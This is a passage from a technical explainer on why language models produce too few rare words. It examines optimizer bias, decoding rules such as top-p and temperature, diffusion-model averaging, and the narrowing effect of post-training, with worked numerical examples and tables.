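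The models gave people's answers too little probability, but mostly in the middle of the range. Words that about 75% of people chose received a probability of about 25% from the model with 2.8 billion parameters. Words that only 1% chose received roughly the right probability. This is not a direct test of rare vocabulary, because an answer that few people choose may still be a common word elsewhere. The models' probabilities correlated only weakly with overall word frequency (0.19), but people's answers had almost no correlation with it (0.01), so the models may be slightly biased towards common words.

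People who fill a gap in a sentence may also choose more obvious words than writers do. If so, a model that matched written text perfectly would still give those words less probability than their share of the answers. The comparison is also rougher because Jacobs and Grobol scored only the first token of each answer, so they used the probability of "was" for "wasp".

Other evidence suggests that larger models handle rare words well. In a study that *Adam's Law* (2026) summarises, larger models predicted low-frequency words "too accurately" to match human reading times. *FreqBLiMP* tested whether models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, using pairs such as "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and the same sentence with "lolled". When very rare words replaced common ones, the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The drop was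 largest where the answer depended on the properties of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive.

### How optimizers can push rare tokens down

The calculation with "sedge" assumed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Most developers of language models use Adam or a related optimizer, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. This keeps the updates at a similar size across the network, but it disturbs the balance between a rare token's few large rises and many small falls.

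Kar (2026) worked out the effect in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. The setting $\beta_2$ controls how long the running estimate retains past gradients, which is about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ training steps. That is 20 steps at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999.

Suppose a token appears in one batch out of every hundred, where a batch is the group of training tokens behind each update. Suppose also that the model gives the token its correct probability, $p$. The gradient of its bias is then $-99p$ in the batch that contains the token and $+p$ in each of the other 99. Under SGD these cancel. Now take $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and divide each gradient by the running estimate:

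- When the token appears, its own large gradient immediately inflates the estimate to about $22p$. The score rises by $99/22$, or about 4.5 learning rates.
- Over the next 99 steps, the estimate decays from $22p$ to about $2p$. The program divides the same small gradient by an ever smaller number, so the falls grow from 0.05 to 0.5 learning rates each and total about 19.7.

The token's score drops even though its probability was correct. As the probability shrinks, the downward gradients become smaller relative to the estimate that each appearance leaves behind, until the score's rises and falls balance again. Here they balance when the token's probability is about 22% of its true frequency. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the rises and falls equally.

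The size of the effect depends on $\kappa$, the average number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimizer's memory. For a token of frequency $q$ and a batch of $B$ tokens, this is:

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

When appearances are regular and far apart, the ratio of the token's final probability to its true frequency approaches:

$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)}$$

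A token that appears ten times per memory length ($\kappa = 0.1$) keeps 97.5% of its frequency, and one that appears once per memory length ($\kappa = 1$) keeps 77.1%. A token keeps 22.4% at $\kappa = 5$ and 3.4% at $\kappa = 10$.

Kar proved the formula for a single bias parameter and a simplified optimizer, RMSProp, which is Adam without its averaging of past gradients. Tokens in real text also arrive irregularly. In simulations with random arrivals, tokens with $\kappa$ a little below 1 ended up slightly above their true frequency, while those with large $\kappa$ fell much further than the formula predicts. Near $\kappa = 5$, typical tokens kept about 3% of their frequency instead of the predicted 22%. A few unusually long gaps between arrivals cause most of the extra decline, because the falls grow larger the longer a gap lasts.

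Kar then trained a small language model on artificial data in which each token depended only on the one before it, so the true probabilities were known. For every token, Kar compared the average predicted probability with the frequency in the training data. At the fixed point the two should be equal, so the logarithm of their ratio should be zero. The table gives the results for rare tokens, those expected to appear less than once in twenty batches. The last column is the divergence between the model and the true distribution over all tokens, and lower is better.

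| Optimizer | Mean log ratio | Typical share of true frequency | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | −0.22 | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −2.72 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | −0.06 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −0.14 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −0.18 | 84% | 0.124 |

With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, Adam gave the typical rare token about a fifteenth of its true probability. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 almost removed this bias. SGD doesn't have the bias, so its −0.22 reflects unfinished training, and differences of that size mean little. The rare-token bias doesn't account for all of the divergence, since Adam at 0.999 had the smallest bias in the table but fitted the true distribution less well than AMSGrad or Coupled Adam.

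Kar suggests several fixes, including AMSGrad and Coupled Adam. AMSGrad divides by the largest estimate so far, so the divisor can't shrink between a token's appearances. Coupled Adam uses one estimate for the whole vocabulary, so a rare token's own history barely affects it. A higher $\beta_2$, a larger batch, or plain SGD for the output biases would also reduce the effect. All of these leave the training objective unchanged, unlike losses that penalise common tokens.

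Whether the effect matters in a large model is unknown. For a token that occurs once in a million and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, batches of 4,096 tokens give a $\kappa$ of about 12, and the formula predicts a severe loss. With batches of four million tokens, closer to the scale of large pretraining runs, $\kappa$ is about 0.01 and the loss is negligible. Kar expects the problem to be more serious when developers train an existing model further on small batches, but nobody has measured it there. Splitting rare words into pieces should also reduce the effect, because a piece like "sed" occurs in "sediment" as well as in "sedge" and so appears far more often than the rare word does.

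Weight decay, another common training setting, can make a model worse at predicting rare tokens. It shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step to keep training stable. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with between 270 million and 3 billion parameters on IMDB film reviews, at different strengths of weight decay. They compared the ordinary average loss with one that counted every token in the vocabulary equally, however rare. In one set of runs, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary loss from 0.051 to 0.068 and the equal-weight loss from 0.066 to 0.163, so a developer who watched only the ordinary loss would have missed most of the damage.

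The main reason for caution is that these models had practically memorised their reviews. They predicted nearly 99% of the training tokens correctly, and the losses were measured on that same text. Pinto and colleagues show that weight decay makes rare tokens harder to memorise, but this effect may not carry over to new text. It was also slight at a weight decay of 0.1, where the equal-weight loss rose only from 0.066 to 0.070.

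### How the output layer stores word frequency

The last layer of a network turns its summary of the context into a score for every token. The summary is a list of numbers, $h$, known as the hidden state. Each token has a list of the same length, $w_i$, its output embedding. The score is:

$$u_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

The dot product $w_i \cdot h$ measures how well the token fits the context, and $b_i$ is the token's bias. Some models, including GPT-2, leave out $b_i$ and have to store word frequency elsewhere.

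In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 stores much of its information about word frequency in a fixed list of numbers, which it adds to every hidden state just before scoring. The list acts as a bias, raising or lowering each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the context. In the smallest GPT-2, these amounts had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency.

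Removing the fixed list made common words less probable and rare ones more probable. In the smallest GPT-2, it also raised the divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training data from 0.14 to 0.83. The list therefore makes the model's overall word frequencies more accurate, and it lowers the scores of rare words because those words are rare. In the two largest versions, removing the list raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17, so those models must store most of the information elsewhere.

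Much of the information about how common each token is probably lies in the output embeddings. If $w_i$ is token $i$'s output embedding and $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state, then $w_i \cdot \bar{h}$ is roughly the token's average score, so tokens whose embeddings point in the direction of $\bar{h}$ are probable in almost every context. Cho and colleagues used the embeddings to predict the logarithm of each token's average probability, and a linear fit explained between 86% and 89% of the variation in four models. To test whether the link was causal, they shifted the embeddings of ten randomly chosen tokens along the direction associated with frequency, aiming to multiply or divide each token's average probability by up to twenty. In GPT-2, the resulting probability typically missed its target by a factor of about 1.2, and other tokens' probabilities hardly changed.

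The word frequencies a model has learned can still override the context. *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* (Nguyen and Chiang, 2017) describes a system that translated an Uzbek sentence quoting the American scientist Anthony Fauci and named the speaker as "James Chan". Margaret Chan, a former head of the World Health Organization, appeared more often in its training data. The dot product of a word's embedding and the hidden state equals the length of the embedding, times the length of the hidden state (19.5 here), times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine measures how well the word fits the context, but more frequent words tend to have longer embeddings, so a frequent word can have a larger dot product than a word that fits better.

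| Candidate | Embedding length | Cosine | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 5.25 | 0.144 | −1.53 | 13.2 |
| Fauci | 4.69 | 0.154 | −1.35 | 12.8 |
| Jenner | 5.23 | 0.120 | −1.59 | 10.7 |

"Fauci" fitted the context better and had the more favourable bias, but "Chan" scored 0.4 higher because its embedding was longer. That made "Chan" about 1.5 times as probable. If both embeddings had a length of 5, "Fauci" would score 13.7 and "Chan" 12.5.

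Nguyen and Chiang fixed all the embeddings at one length and scaled the hidden states in the same way. Translation scores improved significantly on eight of their nine datasets. In the Fauci sentence, the system put unknown-word markers in place of the name, and it produced the right name only after they added a component that links each output word directly to the source word. They trained their systems on at most about eight million words, so the harm to rare words may be much smaller in a model trained on trillions.

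If pretraining had left rare words generally too improbable, raising their scores should improve a model's text under plain random drawing. Kobayashi and colleagues raised them by weakening GPT-2's fixed list during generation, but they used top-p, a form of truncation, instead of plain random drawing. In the second-largest GPT-2, halving the list's strength raised their measure of variety in word sequences from 0.47 to 0.50. Similarity to human text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.90 to 0.91, while perplexity on human text worsened only from 12.7 to 12.9. In the smallest model, a smaller adjustment cut the similarity from 0.85 to 0.18, probably because that model is poor at predicting where a rare word belongs.

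Weakening the list made the text worse when sampling was not truncated. The larger models' gain under top-p may therefore have come from restoring some of the rare words that truncation removes, rather than from correcting a shortage left by pretraining.

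## How decoding removes rare words

A pretrained model can produce most rare words, though it assigns them imperfect probabilities. Whether they appear in its text depends on the decoding rule, and several popular rules exclude nearly all of them.

### One distribution under seven rules

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "She kept his letters in a". It gives "box" a probability of 0.40, "drawer" 0.25, "bag" 0.15 and "tin" 0.10. The other 0.10 covers 1,000 rarer words, such as "reticule" and "creel", at 0.0001 each. Suppose also that these invented figures match how often people choose each word, so one writer in ten uses one of the rarer words.

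| Decoding rule | Chance of "box" | Chance of any rare word | Rare words that can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Plain sampling | 40% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 53% | 0.4% | 1,000 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 15% | 60% | 1,000 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 44% | 0.5% | 46 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 42% | 5.3% | 500 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 44% | 0% | 0 |

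Greedy choice always takes "box". That is the best single guess, but a thousand stories written this way would contain a thousand boxes.

Beam search looks further ahead. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say sixteen, extends each with every possible token, and keeps the sixteen results with the highest total probability. Suppose the next word has the same probabilities as this one. The four common words form sixteen pairs, and the least likely has a probability of 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. The most likely pair containing a rare word has a probability of 0.40 × 0.0001, or 0.00004, so the common pairs take all sixteen places. A rare word survives only if the text after it is far more predictable than the text after the common words.

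With plain sampling, which draws words at random without restriction, one text in ten contains a rare word, as in human writing. Any particular rare word, such as "reticule", appears in only one text in 10,000.

A temperature of 0.7 raises every probability to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and rescales the results to add up to one. "Box" goes from 4,000 to about 140,000 times as likely as "reticule". The rare words' combined share falls from 10% to 0.4%, so this seemingly mild setting removes 96% of their occurrences. A temperature of 0.8 would leave them 1.5%. Raising the temperature above 1 can easily produce too many rare words. At 1.5, each one becomes about six times as likely, but there are a thousand of them, so together they make up 60% of the draws.

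Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and draws from those. With $k$ at 50, the four common words and 46 of the rare words are kept, and the other 954 rare words can never appear. Holtzman and colleagues point out that some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable words and others only one or two, so a fixed $k$ excludes reasonable words in the first case and admits nonsense in the second.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus sampling, to solve this problem. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Here the four common words have a total probability of exactly 0.90, so top-p at 0.9 never produces a rare word. If the model had spread its probability evenly over 1,000 words, top-p would have kept 900 of them.

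Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.05 and the top token's probability is 0.40, the cutoff is 0.02. Min-p would keep "reticule" only if the fraction were 0.00025 or lower. The cutoff is lower in contexts where no token is much more likely than the others.

Developers often combine these rules, which removes even more words. A temperature of 0.7 raises the combined probability of the first three words to 92%, so top-p at 0.9 then also excludes "tin", a word that one writer in ten would use.

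These rules act on a word's probability in its context, not on how common it is in the language. They keep a rare word when the context makes it obvious, as "Prejudice" is after "Pride and". They still remove rare words more often than common ones, because rare words are seldom the obvious choice.

### The same rules applied to GPT-2

The range that Yang and Pan found for a single trained GPT-2, from zero to 1.27 times the human rate, comes from four rules.

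| Decoding rule | Rare-word share | Relative to human | Strings not in the word list | Texts that pass a quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0.00% | 0.00× | 0.00% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 5.56% | 0.48× | 0.24% | 90% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 10.06% | 0.88× | 1.17% | 85% |
| Plain sampling | 14.60% | 1.27× | 3.01% | 52% |
| Human documents | 11.49% | 1.00× | 0.66% | 91% |

A text passes the quality check if its rates of unlisted strings and repeated four-word sequences both fall within the range that covers 95% of the human documents. Top-k text passes as often as human writing but contains half as many rare words, so a developer who looked only at the check would not notice the missing rare words.

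Plain sampling produces too many rare words, and unlisted strings don't fully explain the excess. Among the texts that passed, 13.4% of the model's words were rare, compared with 11.2% of the words in human documents. This fits LeBrun and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 spreads its probability too evenly. The next larger GPT-2 produced even more rare words under plain sampling, at 16.3%. With top-p at 0.95, its share fell to 11.9%, close to the human share, though a matching share doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right rare words in the right places.

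### Models that average instead of drawing

GPT-2 can reach any of these rates because it draws one token at a time from a distribution. Continuous diffusion models such as ELF don't draw tokens from a distribution. They start from random noise, refine an embedding for every position, and choose words only at the end.

ELF learns to predict the finished embedding from a noisy one by minimizing squared error. When several words are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the probability-weighted average of their embeddings. In the letters sentence, "box" would contribute 40% of that average and "reticule" 0.01%. The next step starts near the common words, which makes the rare ones even less likely. Plain sampling would produce some rare word in one text out of ten, but the average never matches a rare word's embedding.

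Yang and Pan tested where ELF loses rare words. They gave it the embeddings of human documents without any noise, and its final step recovered the right token at all but one of 124,212 positions, so the final step can write rare words. They then added noise to human documents and had the model remove it. Whether a rare word survived depended heavily on the probability of its strongest competitor. The model lost 7% of the rare words in the tenth of cases where the competitor had the least probability, and 92% in the tenth where it had the most.

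ELF loses rare words before it makes its final word choices, and changing how it makes those choices recovers few of them. By then, one word has more than 99% of the probability at 95% to 98% of positions. Replacing the usual greedy choice with random sampling at a temperature of 2 raised the rare-word share only from 4.70% to 4.83%. LangFlow, a separately developed model that also feeds an average back at every step, produced rare words at 0.72 to 0.82 times the human rate, regardless of the number of steps.

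LLaDA, a diffusion model that chooses actual tokens to fill in blanks, behaves more like GPT-2. Its rare-word share was 6.9% when it always took the likeliest token, and 11.2% when it drew tokens at random and filled the blanks in random order. Yang and Pan generated only 100 LLaDA texts per setting, and LLaDA had different training data, but the difference between its settings supports their explanation.

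GRAFT, their repair, restores a choice between words without retraining the model:

1. Start a text from noise and stop part-way, while many positions still have several candidates.
2. Read the probability of every word at every position.
3. Find positions where a rare word has a probability above 0.08 but is not the favourite, and fix up to eight of the strongest in place.
4. Restart from the same noise with those words present from the first step, so that the rest of the text forms around them.

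After four rounds, a final full run generates the text with up to 32 words held fixed. The restart is necessary because later steps undo a small push towards a rare word, and a large push partway through damages the surrounding words.

| Model | Rare-word share before GRAFT, relative to human | After |
|---|---|---|
| ELF-B | 0.42× | 0.82× |
| ELF-M | 0.48× | 1.01× |
| ELF-L | 0.64× | 1.10× |
| LangFlow | 0.77× | 1.25× |

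LangFlow overshot because it started closer to the human rate. Yang and Pan used one set of samples to choose a smaller dose for it, which gave 1.03 times the human rate. As a control, they ran the same procedure on ELF-B but fixed the model's most likely word at each position instead of the rare one. The share rose only from 5.0% to 5.3%, so the gain comes from the choice of word rather than the restarts.

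GRAFT takes about 2.2 times as long as ordinary generation. It restores only rare words that come close to being chosen, so it would not help the letters sentence, where "reticule", at 0.0001, is far below the 0.08 threshold. It also can't restore words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. The repaired texts still contain more than twice as many unlisted strings as human writing.

### Why developers cut the tail

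If a model's probabilities were right, plain sampling would reproduce human word use and truncation would only do harm. In practice, plain sampling and extreme truncation both produce bad text. Holtzman and colleagues showed this in 2020 by having the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 5,000 web passages with each decoding method. They measured how predictable the continuations were under the model and how often they got stuck repeating a phrase.

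| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |

Given a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search wrote "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over. Each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, the larger GPT-2 models tended to end the text immediately.

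The most probable text can be very odd, which *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues) illustrates with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but getting it would be very surprising. Human sentences are like the sequences with 60 heads. Each of these is far less likely than 100 heads, but there are so many that together they come up about 8% of the time.

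Meister and colleagues argue that writers keep the information in each word close to the average expected at that point. Their decoding rule ranks words by how close they are to that average and keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. In the letters sentence, the average is 2.15, where a word's information is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. "Tin" is closest at 2.30 and "box" is fourth at 0.92, so a total of 0.5 would keep "tin", "bag" and "drawer" and drop "box". The rule can drop the most probable word, but it ranks rare words, at 9.2, last.

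Researchers disagree about whether good text has to be improbable. *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) reviews other explanations for why a model's most probable text can be poor. One is noise in the training data. If a prompt has 10,000 equally good continuations, and one training example in 1,000 copies the prompt, the copy is ten times as likely as any good continuation. But models have preferred empty outputs even when their training data contained none, so noise can't be the only cause. Eikema suggests that models also have to treat similar contexts alike to handle new ones, which spreads probability thinly over many texts and lets a poor one become the most probable. Eikema has not tested this hypothesis.

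Plain sampling fails in the opposite way, by picking improbable words too often. In a continuation of a news story about stranded whales, GPT-2 invented an animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues attribute such errors to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much probability. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to tokens that make no sense, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

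Holtzman and colleagues combined human judges' ratings with the model's probabilities in a score that rewards both quality and variety. Top-p at 0.95 got 0.97, plain sampling 0.67, and top-k at 40 only 0.19. Truncated text at first scored close to zero because the measure penalises rules that make most tokens impossible. The researchers therefore mixed 10% of the model's original distribution into the truncated methods before scoring them, so the 0.97 is for a slightly different rule from the one people use.

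### What a cutoff can guarantee

Why does discarding low-probability tokens work so well? In 2024, Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a mathematical answer. Suppose the model gives every token at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Take a token that can never occur in this context. The true probabilities of all the other tokens add up to one, so the model gives them at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. The impossible token can have at most what remains:

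$$\hat{p}_i \le 1 - e^{-\delta}$$

If a model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability, no impossible token can get more than 5%. A cutoff at 5% then removes every impossible token, but it also removes all 1,000 rare words in the letters sentence. A cutoff at 0.01% would be guaranteed to remove every impossible token only if the model gave every token at least 99.99% of its true probability, which is implausibly accurate.

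Finlayson and colleagues then try to derive a more precise test from one known source of error, the softmax bottleneck. The largest GPT-2 summarises the context in 1,600 numbers and uses them to score about 50,000 tokens. It can't set all those scores independently, so there are many distributions it can't produce. When the true distribution is one of these, the model instead learns the distribution with the lowest log loss among those it can produce.

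At that point, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the hidden state is zero. The average output embedding must therefore be the same under the model's probabilities and the true ones:

$$W^\top \hat{p} = W^\top p^*$$

Here $W$ holds the output embeddings, $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution and $p^*$ is the true one. This equation limits what the true distribution could be. If every distribution that satisfies it gives a token nonzero probability, the token must be possible, even if the model gives it a low probability.

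A toy model with three tokens and a single-number hidden state shows how this test can reverse the usual ranking. The tokens have embeddings of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model gives them probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%, so the average embedding is about 0.586. The example assumes that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. A distribution of 0%, about 70% and about 30% has the same average and stays within that limit, so the first token's true probability might be zero. No allowed distribution gives the third token zero. The test therefore keeps the 17% token and rejects the 33% one, which a simple probability cutoff could not do.

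Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on four sizes of GPT-2 using MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. When the rules discarded a lot, the new method scored higher than the equivalent cutoff at every size (87.8 to 85.0 on the smallest). At milder settings, neither was consistently better. Human raters preferred the new method only slightly, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another. The method added about 0.1 seconds of computation per token, even with an approximation that uses only a small part of the embedding matrix.

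### Errors that build up over a long text

A larger model might need less truncation if its errors shrank with size. Cao and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's entropy per token on its own text with its log loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model's distribution matches that of human text. They call a model entropy-calibrated when the two are equal.

In the letters sentence, the model's probabilities are correct, so the entropy and the log loss are both 2.15. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the entropy to 1.19 but raises the log loss to 2.40, mainly because people still write rare words and the model now gives them lower probabilities. Top-p at 0.9 lowers the entropy to 1.26 and makes the log loss infinite.

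Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as a passage went on, while the entropy of the text they generated kept rising over as many as 1,024 tokens. During training, a model always predicts from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it predicts from its own output, so each slightly odd token makes the next prediction less reliable. They cite an earlier result showing that if a model's average error per token is $\varepsilon$, the entropy at step $t$ can differ from the log loss by up to $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. With an error of 0.01, the gap can be up to 0.11 at the first token and 3.2 at the thousandth.

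Increasing model size narrowed the gap very little for ordinary text. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap to a power of model size. A simplified model based on the share of items seen only once in training predicts an exponent of −0.10 for stories, which means that cutting the gap to a tenth would take $10^{10}$ times as much data. The measured exponents for text were around zero in the older families, Pythia and Llama 2, and about −0.13 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which still implies around 50 million times as much data. Code improved faster, with an exponent of about −0.35 in the newer families, or roughly 700 times as much data for the same reduction.

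The experiments varied only model size, so these projections assume that data grows in proportion to it. Three datasets are also too few to establish a law. But the pattern would explain why people use similar truncation settings for small and large models.

Lowering the temperature reduced the models' entropy and raised their log loss, as in the letters example. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, had the same two effects. In the largest assistant models, entropy fell below log loss, so their own writing was more predictable than their ability to predict human text justified. Assistants can therefore write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift, but they cover what people write less well.

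### Why the cost is avoidable in principle

Cao and colleagues prove that a model can become calibrated without any rise in log loss. An ordinary temperature treats all unlikely tokens alike. Their method also considers what would follow each one. It changes the probability of a token $y_t$ after the text $y_{<t}$ to:

$$\tilde{p}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \exp\{(1+\alpha_t)\log \hat{p}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha_t H(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})\}$$

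$H$ is the future entropy, the model's total uncertainty about the rest of the text if it chooses this token. $\alpha_t$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and a value of zero leaves the model unchanged. The first term sharpens the distribution as a low temperature does, and the second lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high future entropy.

Suppose "reticule" and a garbled string both have a probability of 0.0001. The text stays coherent after "reticule" but becomes incoherent after the garbled string, where the future entropy is higher by 20. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.1, "reticule" becomes $e^2$ (about seven) times as likely as the string, whereas top-p would have discarded both.

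The proof works backwards from the last token. At each position, the procedure picks the $\alpha_t$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text. Since $\alpha_t$ can be zero, this step can't raise the log loss. At the best value, the derivative of the log loss with respect to $\alpha_t$ is zero, which makes the model's entropy over the rest of the text equal to its log loss there. A separate network then learns to predict the future entropy, and the procedure moves one token back. If those networks predict accurately, the whole text is calibrated to within a small error.

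This procedure is impractical as written because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, or about 50 million for a 1,000-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000. Training each predictor requires generating many continuations. Cao and colleagues suggest looking only a few tokens ahead, which would weaken the guarantee. The proof also assumes that a network can learn to predict future entropy well, which they did not test.

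### Which words a rule puts out of reach

A decoding rule that makes a word impossible does more damage than one that makes it less frequent. In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) measured how often decoding makes it impossible to produce words that people wrote. They picked 100 words at random from those ranked between 10,000 and 40,000 in a web corpus, such as "crimson", "dubious" and "tyranny". The most common, "offenders", occurs about five times per million words, so all 100 are below a Zipf frequency of 4, the cutoff for a rare word.

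For each word, they found ten passages in books and gave a model the 256 tokens before it. In what they call a forced-path audit, they then fed in the word the author had used, one token at a time, and checked whether each token would have survived the decoding rule. A word counts as reachable only if all its tokens survive:

$$R(w, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,t_i \text{ survives the rule}\,]$$

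Here $w$ is the word, $c$ is the passage and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the word's tokens. The Word Coverage Score is the average of $R$ over all 1,000 passages. The table shows results at the developers' recommended settings, or the nearest settings that Awad and colleagues tested.

| Model | Settings | Word Coverage Score | Words unreachable in all ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | top-p 0.9, temperature 0.7 | 0.230 | 31% |
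| Gemma-4-E4B (base) | top-p 0.95, top-k 64, temperature 1 | 0.173 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | top-p 0.95, temperature 0.7 | 0.160 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | top-p 0.8, top-k 20, temperature 0.7 | 0.144 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20, temperature 0.7 | 0.124 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it (assistant) | top-p 0.95, top-k 64, temperature 1 | 0.059 | 57% |

The models could have written the author's word in only 59 to 230 of the 1,000 passages. Even at a temperature of 1.5, all three truncation rules still excluded many words.

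Words can score low even when the model's probabilities are right. The model in the letters example matches human writing perfectly, but top-p at 0.9 gives its 1,000 rare words a score of zero. A word with a high score can still appear less often than it does in human writing, because the model may give a reachable word too little probability.

The passages come from books published before 1919. Awad and colleagues chose them for their varied vocabulary and to avoid the uniformity of modern web text, but this choice could bias the scores in either direction. Models train mostly on recent writing, so they may give an Edwardian novelist's choice of word a lower probability than a living writer's. But old books are free to copy and circulate widely online, so some of these passages may have been in the training data, which would make the rule less likely to exclude their words. The study also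 covers only English and models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Scores for different model families are only roughly comparable, because the rule has more chances to exclude a word when a model's vocabulary splits it into more tokens.

These limits matter less when comparing a base model with the assistant built from it, since both are tested on the same words and passages. Averaged over all the matched settings, the score fell from 0.290 for base models to 0.277 for assistants. This difference is much smaller than the effect of the decoding settings, but models varied widely. Gemma-4-E4B's score fell by two thirds after post-training, from 0.173 to 0.059 at the same settings, while Gemma-3-12B's score rose. The score may also miss some effects of post-training, since a word that became ten times less likely would still count as reachable if it stayed above the cutoff.

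## How post-training narrows the distribution

Gemma-4-E4B's coverage fell after post-training, which shows that this training can make many words less probable. Most developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a base model to imitate example answers. They then use preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly.

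### Imitating example answers

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same log loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more uniform body of text. The example answers may come from a few contractors who follow one set of instructions, or from another assistant model. A model that fits the examples perfectly produces words and openings at the same rates as the examples, so if nine in ten example stories begin with the weather, nine in ten of the model's stories will too.

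Most requests in such data also have only one example answer. A request for a poem about a heron may have a thousand good answers, but the data contains one. A model that memorises this request and its answer gives that poem nearly all the probability, which lowers its training loss.

### Rewarding preferred answers

Preference training starts from comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model, usually another neural network, then learns to give each answer a score, its reward, that predicts these choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters pick answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

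$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the new model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. Without this penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. With it, the best possible model is:

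$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is the optimum. The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

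Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write "a heron stood in the sedge below the weir" and "a bird stood in the grass by the river", and raters slightly prefer the second, more generic sentence. The table shows how often the post-trained model would choose the generic sentence over the specific one.

| Raters who pick the generic sentence | Reward difference | Model's choice at $\beta = 0.5$ | Model's choice at $\beta = 0.1$ |
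|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 98% |

At $\beta = 1$, the model would match the raters' split exactly. At 0.1, a value developers have used, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so a 55–45 preference becomes a probability ratio of 7.4. In the earlier sentence about letters, the same preference against every rare word would cut rare words' combined share from 10% to 1.5%.

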